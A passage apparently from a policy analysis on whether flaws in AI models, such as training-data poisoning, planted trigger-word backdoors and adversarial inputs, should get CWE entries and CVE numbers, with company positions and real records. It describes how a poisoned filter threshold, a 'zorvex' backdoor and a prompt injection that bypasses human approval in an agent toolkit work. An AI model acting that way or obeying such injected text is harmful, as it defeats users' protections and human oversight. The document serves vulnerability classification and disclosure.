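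CWE has also extended its scope before. When it began in 2006, MITRE described it as a dictionary of "common software weaknesses". MITRE's *CWE Version 3.4 Now Available* (2019) still announced a ranking of the "Most Dangerous Software Errors". In 2020, MITRE added hardware. The list now includes defects in semiconductors (CWE-1248), poor protection against sudden changes in voltage (CWE-1247), and chips that mishandle extreme cold (CWE-1351). Because the list already includes faults that aren't in source code, it is hard to exclude a model's faults for that reason alone.

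The newest hardware entry, CWE-1461 on circuits that behave differently from their simulation, also shows how MITRE can fill a gap in coverage. According to MITRE, the gap was already known, and a group of 26 people from government, universities and companies such as Intel, NXP and Siemens worked out the entry's definition, examples and detection methods.

An engineer can check a chip's circuit against its written design. For the email filter, the closest equivalent is the set of labelled messages that shows what counts as malicious, and the attacker changed those labelled messages. Hardware is therefore a good precedent for describing how a company handles its training data, where a reviewer can compare practice with a stated rule, but a weaker one for describing what is wrong inside the weights.

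### Failures by chance and faults that stay

An entry about models need not leave reviewers arguing over error rates, although critics could object that models make some mistakes even when nobody has interfered with them. In ordinary software, too, a weakness that is always present may cause failures only by chance. In a race condition (CWE-362), two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordinating, which may cause a failure only when their timing happens to coincide. The failure might occur once in a million runs, even though the coordination is always missing. Similarly, the "not junk" button accepts unlimited reports even on days when nobody abuses it.

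This reply works for entries that describe a practice, but not for entries that describe a result. CWE-1434, for example, refers to an unacceptably high rate of errors, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Setting an acceptable average rate wouldn't be enough, because changes chosen by an attacker do far more harm than random changes of the same size.

MITRE has already rejected another objection, that CWE shouldn't list weaknesses nobody can fully repair. It published CWE-1427 even though it doubts that a model can always recognise a malicious prompt. A similar hardware entry is "Improper Protection of Physical Side Channels" (CWE-1300). A chip's power consumption can reveal something about the secrets it is processing, and designers can reduce this leak but can't stop the chip from using power.

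However, an entry without specific methods of detection and prevention belongs at the class level, and MITRE restricts or discourages mapping vulnerabilities to many classes. An entry about undetectable backdoors might therefore be good for teaching but almost useless for recording a real vulnerability. The entry on influence is more useful in the case of the email filter, because a cap on reports prevents the attack.

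### Disputed causes and duplicates

Root cause mapping depends on knowing the root cause, and researchers still disagree about why small changes to an input fool models. An entry that adopted one explanation might turn out to be wrong. MITRE can avoid this by describing the weakness in terms researchers agree on, such as the absence of a second barrier, and putting the explanations in a note.

CWE could also work from cases, as the researchers behind its forerunner did when they sorted real vulnerabilities without waiting for a theory of programming errors. AI cases are still scarce, though, and Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerabilities in AVID. The objection hardly applies to poisoning anyway, because a one-line calculation shows why 20 false labels moved the threshold.

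Duplication is a more serious risk, since the trial entries on origin and integrity and on base models were both close to existing ones. But CWE contains very fine distinctions elsewhere. It has two file path entries, "Path Traversal: '../filedir'" (CWE-24) and "Path Traversal: '..\filedir'" (CWE-28), whose names differ only in the direction of the slash. It also has separate entries for unsafe text in SQL, LDAP, XPath and XQuery queries, which are easier to justify because developers have to neutralise different characters in each language.

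MITRE can approach the question gradually, as it did with prompt injection. In July 2024, it added an example of prompt injection to CWE-77, the general entry on command injection. Four months later, it published a separate entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, beneath CWE-77. This was the only new weakness in version 4.16. For poisoning, MITRE could first add a poisoned training set as an example to CWE-345, then create a separate entry if analysts found that the general advice didn't help them.

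Whether an entry calls for a different remedy seems a better test than whether its wording overlaps with another entry's. An entry on limiting outsiders' influence passes, because verifying where data came from would not have protected the filter. An entry on unchecked base models mostly fails, because a customer would respond much as it would to any component it can't inspect. If two entries still overlap, version 5.0 allows MITRE to record the overlap.

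### What has happened to proposals

Anyone can propose a weakness. MITRE's *Contribute Weakness Content to CWE* requires a proposer to supply contact details, a description, related weaknesses and references. The proposal goes into the CWE team's queue and, after internal processing, into a GitHub repository where CWE's partners can follow it and comment. The *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* is only for suggestions the team has already approved for development, so a proposer needs MITRE's agreement before writing a full entry.

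According to MITRE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, members of the CWE and CVE communities set up the AI Working Group to find and fix gaps in the CWE's coverage of AI weaknesses. The group's known successes are the three entries published since July 2024, all of which concern how a product uses a finished model.

Version 5.0 kept the same four weaknesses in the AI-specific grouping and left the note on research gaps unchanged, according to MITRE's comparison with version 4.20. The published list contains only accepted proposals, so the lack of an entry on poisoning doesn't show that MITRE has rejected one. Somebody may have already proposed one, and the working group may still be discussing how to separate the weakness from the attack.

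A proposer would have to name the related weaknesses, and CWE-345 would be the obvious one. CWE-345 already covers a dataset from a dubious seller reasonably well, so the "not junk" button would be a stronger example. The 20 reports would pass any check of their origin and still let malicious mail through.

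## Whether a flaw in a model gets a CVE number

Even if MITRE published an entry on outsiders' influence over training data, an organisation called a CVE Numbering Authority would still have to decide whether the "not junk" button in a particular email filter should get a CVE number. Many of these authorities are the companies whose products have the flaws.

Having a CVE number can affect whether a flaw is found and patched. Spring and colleagues explain that every entry in the US National Vulnerability Database must have one. US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners also tend to look up CVE numbers for the software versions they find, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no number.

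### What a number needs

The CVE Program's rules require a record to name at least one affected product, with details such as its supplier and its versions or dates. The authorities that assign CVE numbers should not give one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. If the email company built its filter only for its own staff, the flaw involving the "not junk" button would get no number, however dangerous it was. A flaw in a filter sold as an online service could get one, with a tag showing that the product exists only on the supplier's servers.

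The authority with the most suitable scope, often the product's supplier, has the right to decide first whether a flaw gets a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must determine whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, another authority assigns the number.

Version numbers are hard to apply to a product that keeps learning. The filter's code might stay at version 3.2 all year while monthly retraining moves its threshold. Every copy of version 3.2 has the unlimited button, but only copies retrained on the 20 false reports have the threshold of 5.67. A record about the threshold would have to give dates or identify the parameter file.

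Authorities count flaws by considering whether a developer could fix each one independently. A limit on customers' reports would hinder both attackers who want to raise the threshold and attackers who want to lower it, so one CVE number should cover both attacks. The mislabelled invoices need a different fix, so they would need their own number if they count as a vulnerability.

Customers mostly want to learn about a fix from a CVE record, but under the rules, authorities are to assign CVE numbers whether or not a fix exists.

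Flaws in filters are harder to number because, under the rules, an attack that merely bypasses detection should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. The sender who reworded a malicious message until its score fell from 5.8 to 4.8 only bypassed detection, so this would not normally get a number. But the 20 false reports changed the filter for every customer, which an authority could reasonably call a loss of integrity. The rules also advise authorities who can't reach a clear decision to assign a number.

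### A thought experiment from 2020

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They tried assigning numbers first to algorithms, the general procedures developers use to train models, and then to individual trained models. Their example for algorithms was VU#425163, CERT/CC's warning that attackers can cause misclassification in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step. Their example for trained models was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two published programs that detect people in images.

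If flaws in models got CVE numbers, researchers would keep discovering them much as before. Academics were already finding these flaws and had published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. But every trained model known in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so each new model would be released with open CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues thought this could be a useful warning.

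Analysts who receive reports would have to learn about machine learning and decide what counts as the same product. Developers had rebuilt Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors, in several programming frameworks, and many trained versions were available for download. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred CVE numbers a year for models, compared with about 20,000 for all products in 2019.

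Analysis normally means finding a flaw's cause and a countermeasure. Nobody knew which lines of code to change, but a record about one model at least allows specific advice. For example, a site could counter the T-shirt by requiring uniforms or installing infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. A record about gradient descent could contain only general advice, and its publisher wouldn't know whom to warn, because no list shows which products use which algorithm.

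Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and allow time for a fix, which would conflict with machine-learning researchers' tendency to publish flaws without warning anyone. Some machine-learning researchers might also stop sharing trained models if they saw a CVE number as a black mark against their work.

Repair is the hardest stage. Vendors rarely disclose the models or algorithms in proprietary products, so a scanner can't identify the vulnerable ones, and an owner who knew a product was vulnerable might have no fix to install. Spring and colleagues still saw some value in CVE numbers, because owners would learn how many vulnerable systems they had and could protect them better or stop using them.

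Part of this is out of date, because companies now publish many models under names and version numbers, which makes it easier to treat a model as a product. But tests of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues in 2025 suggest that models have not become much easier to repair.

### Early cases

Spring and colleagues also tested the gradient descent note against the numbering rules of the time. No company or standards body owns gradient descent, so nobody could act as its supplier. By contrast, the MD5 algorithm, which has a CVE number, has a published standard and a body responsible for it. The rules otherwise favoured assigning a number, because they called for a single CVE number when there is no secure way to use a specification, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. The current rules contain the same provision.

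Several of CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless preferred to treat the note as a weakness. They pointed out that not every trained model receives input from attackers, and that many organisations require staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly. The only known remedy was to add other layers of protection. Spring and colleagues left the question open, but the analysts had the better argument. A CVE number is meant to help an owner learn about a particular product, and one that applied to nearly every neural network would not do that.

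CVE-2019-20634, which covers the copying of Proofpoint's email filter, is a much easier case because it involves a specific product with an owner. The owner could stop revealing exact scores without retraining anything, although the filter would still misclassify the same messages.

In another case, CVE-2019-8760, Apple fixed a flaw in Face ID, its face recognition for unlocking devices, by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple has published no details, so it's unclear what was wrong. But the case shows that a flaw repaired by changing a model can get a CVE number in the ordinary way if the model is part of a product with an owner and versions.

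### The CVE Program's guidance

The CVE rules forbid authorities from deciding whether to assign a number solely by the type of technology, and list AI as an example, so an authority can't reject a report just because the flaw is in a model. It still has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, which people in the programme have found difficult.

Keller's *No CVE, no problem* dates the programme's AI Working Group to August 2024. That December, a CVE Board member said clear limits for AI were urgently needed, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape the scope of CVE (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024). The working group surveyed its members on which cases should get a CVE number, and the CVE Program (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still defining its terms, including how a model, a system, an architecture and parameters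 differ.

The Board wanted to air the group's recommendations before issuing formal guidance, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 8 January. The group published its guidance as a blog post on 18 February 2025. By the next day, the CWE AI Working Group had commented on the post, and its authors were seeking reactions from numbering authorities and other AI groups, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 19 February. The post was thus part of a consultation and did not replace the numbering rules.

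By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October list the playbook's main subjects as prompt injection and flaws in loading model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Those two subjects are relatively easy to handle, because an authority can assign a CVE number to a fault in the surrounding software without deciding whether weights can be vulnerable.

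### What companies want

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the group's view further. It compares a model to a database in a SQL injection attack, where the database works as designed and the fault is in the application that passes it unsafe queries. NVIDIA argues that a model that leaks training data or misreads an altered image is likewise only performing inference, and that the application should have controlled access or detected the attack.

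NVIDIA would approve a CVE number for a model only if it meets two conditions. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the issue must be specific to that model, so that a number helps users identify and repair it. NVIDIA says that nearly all proposed cases meet neither condition.

The comparison works well for Proofpoint's scores, but less well for adversarial inputs. Applications have no defence against these inputs comparable to parameterised queries, so assigning the CVE number to the application instead of the model doesn't give anyone a patch. NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome, because it publishes both models and the software that runs them. Its position would keep most CVE numbers off the models, but not off the software.

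OpenAI is a numbering authority for its own products (OpenAI, 2025). Its policy of 20 November 2025 excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through other channels. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to flaws on its servers. The policy doesn't mention poisoned training data or backdoors.

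OpenAI sells access to models that run on its servers, so it would rarely assign a CVE number to a flaw in one of them, even if the flaw counted as a security problem. This spares the company some bad publicity, but it also has a practical reason, because customers can't install a patch on OpenAI's servers. They might still want to know that a model gave manipulated answers for a month, because they may have acted on those answers. The CVE Program's rules allow records for hosted services, and the right of first refusal doesn't give OpenAI the final decision on flaws that are already public.

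Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (15 January 2026) argues for extending the CVE Program to AI. It says the programme's traditional scope creates blind spots by leaving out harmful artefacts such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets. The company prefers an extension to a new system because security teams already use the programme and would adopt the changes faster. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, which would have more to detect if more threats had CVE numbers.

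Palo Alto Networks is right that much remains outside the CVE system, especially datasets, but it describes the gap too broadly. Under the existing numbering rules, a product that someone has modified to become malicious, for instance with a backdoor, may count as a vulnerability, but the rules exclude general-purpose code that was malicious by design. An authority could therefore give CVE numbers to some backdoored models.

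*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes a separate database instead, with its own "AI-CVE" numbers and "AI-CWE" weakness types. Each record would identify the model's type and version and give a root cause, such as a data problem. This format would suit flaws in models better than the present one, but a product with flaws in both its model and the surrounding program might need records in two systems.

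Companies also differ in which reports they accept. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. It reports acceptance rates of 90% for copying a model, 80% for adversarial examples and 71% for prompt injection, but only 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. A company can accept a report without giving the flaw a CVE number. NVIDIA regards some of these attacks as normal inference, but many vendors evidently treat them as security problems.

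### A published model with a planted backdoor

Suppose an intruder alters a popular base model on its publisher's computers so that it classifies any message containing "zorvex" as benign. The email company and many others download the altered model and build filters on it. A year later, a researcher finds the trigger.

The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes, because the model fails at its task in a way that lets malware through, and other models don't have this backdoor. With a CVE number, every customer could check for the file and replace it. NVIDIA accepts that a number may be warranted in one case, deliberately backdoored models, though it considers supply-chain measures, such as checking where data and models came from, often better. Those measures could have prevented the attack, but they do less for a company that has been running the model for a year and needs to learn about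 the backdoor.

Under the CVE Program's rules, whether a backdoor gets a number depends largely on how it got into the model. Since the intruder modified a legitimate product, an authority may assign the backdoor a CVE number. If the publisher had built the model to be malicious from the start, it would look more like malware, which the rules exclude. The downloaded file and the danger to the email company could be the same in both cases. Gaperon-8B, whose developers announced its harmless backdoor, would probably get no number either, because it has no evident security impact and the rules exclude vulnerabilities that developers create deliberately for research or teaching.

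The list of affected products would be hard to complete. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE number, and the same rule could sensibly apply to models that share weights. But fine-tuning weakens some backdoors and leaves others intact, so somebody would have to test each derived model before listing it as affected. If the misbehaviour appears only after rounding, as in the attack by Egashira and colleagues, the record also has to include the rounding methods that trigger it. The rounding software works as designed, so the customer has to replace the model.

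NVIDIA's exception covers only deliberate poisoning, but the answers to its own two questions can both be yes without any poisoning. Nobody had poisoned Cylance's antivirus model, but its bias towards text from a video game let malware through and was specific to that product, so both answers are again yes. NVIDIA's argument is therefore sound for attacks that work on models in general, but it doesn't justify excluding an accidental fault specific to one model. The rule on detection bypass would be a stronger reason not to give Cylance's flaw a CVE number.

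### What the records contain

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. In this "actor-critic" system, one part proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system labelled each record as unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's 2025 classification of attacks.

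About 1.57% of the records (roughly 2,000) concerned AI. Traditional supply chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340), and adversarial AI made up 0.52% (about 670). Disclosures with adversarial implications increased from 2024, but some of NIST's categories remained poorly represented.

The abstract gives no error rates for the system, and even a small one could distort the counts for such rare categories. If the system had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial AI, it would have produced about 630 false cases, nearly as many as it reported in total. The figures are only a rough indication that AI-related records are a small share and that most of them involve ordinary software flaws. An "adversarial" record may also describe an application that is open to prompt injection rather than a flaw in a model.

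Far fewer records cite the four weakness entries specific to AI. *GCVE's Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 records for CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026. *GCVE's Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* listed six for CWE-1039, and the database had three for CWE-1426, on unchecked output. The fourth entry, CWE-1434, had no clear example when MITRE published it.

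These counts understate the number of AI-related vulnerabilities because most of the entries are recent and analysts can file many cases under older entries such as code injection.

The recent prompt-injection records concern applications and tools. In one from October 2026, a logged-in user of the software development platform GitLab could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially run commands as other users. In one from August, a crafted prompt could bypass the human approval step in an Amazon toolkit for agents and run code on the host computer. Each record lists an owner, the affected versions and an upgrade that fixes the product. NVIDIA's preferred arrangement works for such cases because the upgrades block specific attacks, and customers don't have to wait for a model that never follows an attacker's instructions.

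The records for CWE-1039 are more mixed. One concerns Cisco products whose Snort engine failed to inspect certain file-transfer traffic, and its description mentions no learned model. Another concerns a chatbot that a user could manipulate into listing other people's credentials, which fits CWE-1427 better. The clearest match is CVE-2025-26644, a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in by face or fingerprint. MITRE uses it as the example in the CWE-1039 entry, explaining that altered input could make the model accept false biometric data. The record lists the affected versions of Windows but no separate model.

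### Flaws found by AI

Most of the CVE Program's recent work on AI concerns the number of vulnerabilities that AI systems now find in ordinary software, rather than flaws in models. The people who check, number and fix these vulnerabilities can't keep up. The Program already had 327,000 records in spring 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

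More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for an online forum on this subject on 30 July 2026. In its notes, the CVE Program (2026) describes large increases in reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms, and heavy pressure on volunteer maintainers. Some participants mentioned prompt attacks as a new risk. Participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme, and the notes contain no decision about flaws in models.

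The *CVE Program's Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for leading AI companies that want to assign CVE numbers to the vulnerabilities they discover. The companies have to supply reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings. They may not number a flaw if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, they may number it after 72 hours if no other CNA has.

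The pilot supplements the existing rules and sets no new test for backdoors, poisoned data or adversarial inputs. If OpenAI took part and its AI found a memory error in someone else's library, the pilot would govern how OpenAI assigned the error a CVE number. OpenAI's assignment policy would still not cover a jailbreak of its own model.

### Scoring a failure that happens only sometimes

Many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to help decide what to fix first. In version 3.1, the base score depends on eight factors, which include whether an attacker can work over a network, needs an account, or can damage the system's integrity, but do not include the attack's success rate.

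The closest CVSS metric to a success rate is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. An attack that works half the time and one that works once in 100 attempts could therefore get the same score. The record for Amazon's toolkit rates complexity high and gives a score of 8.1. With low complexity and the other metrics unchanged, the score would be 9.8. Version 4.0 of CVSS adds a separate metric for conditions that an attack requires, but still has no place for a percentage. The same record gives a score of 9.2 under that version.

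Ignoring the rate is often reasonable, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 95%, so someone who can send 300 differently worded messages will probably get one past the filter. The rate matters much more if the attacker has only one chance, or if the company blocks a sender after ten failures.

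Microsoft (2023) counts an adversarial input as a vulnerability only if a clear change to a valid input "consistently" leads to wrong outputs and has a demonstrable security impact. This excludes reports of isolated mistakes, which every model makes. Read strictly, it would also exclude an attack that works once in 100 attempts, even though an attacker could repeat it until it succeeded.

The choice of product also affects the score. Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent note 10.0, because CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case and someone might use the algorithm to steer a car. They suspected that CVSS was at fault. The Windows Hello flaw scores only 5.1, because the attack is local, has high complexity and affects one login system. An analyst who scores a particular product can account for such limits. The record's description could also give the measured success rate and the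 number of attempts, so that customers can judge the danger based on their own defenses, such as whether they block senders after ten failures.
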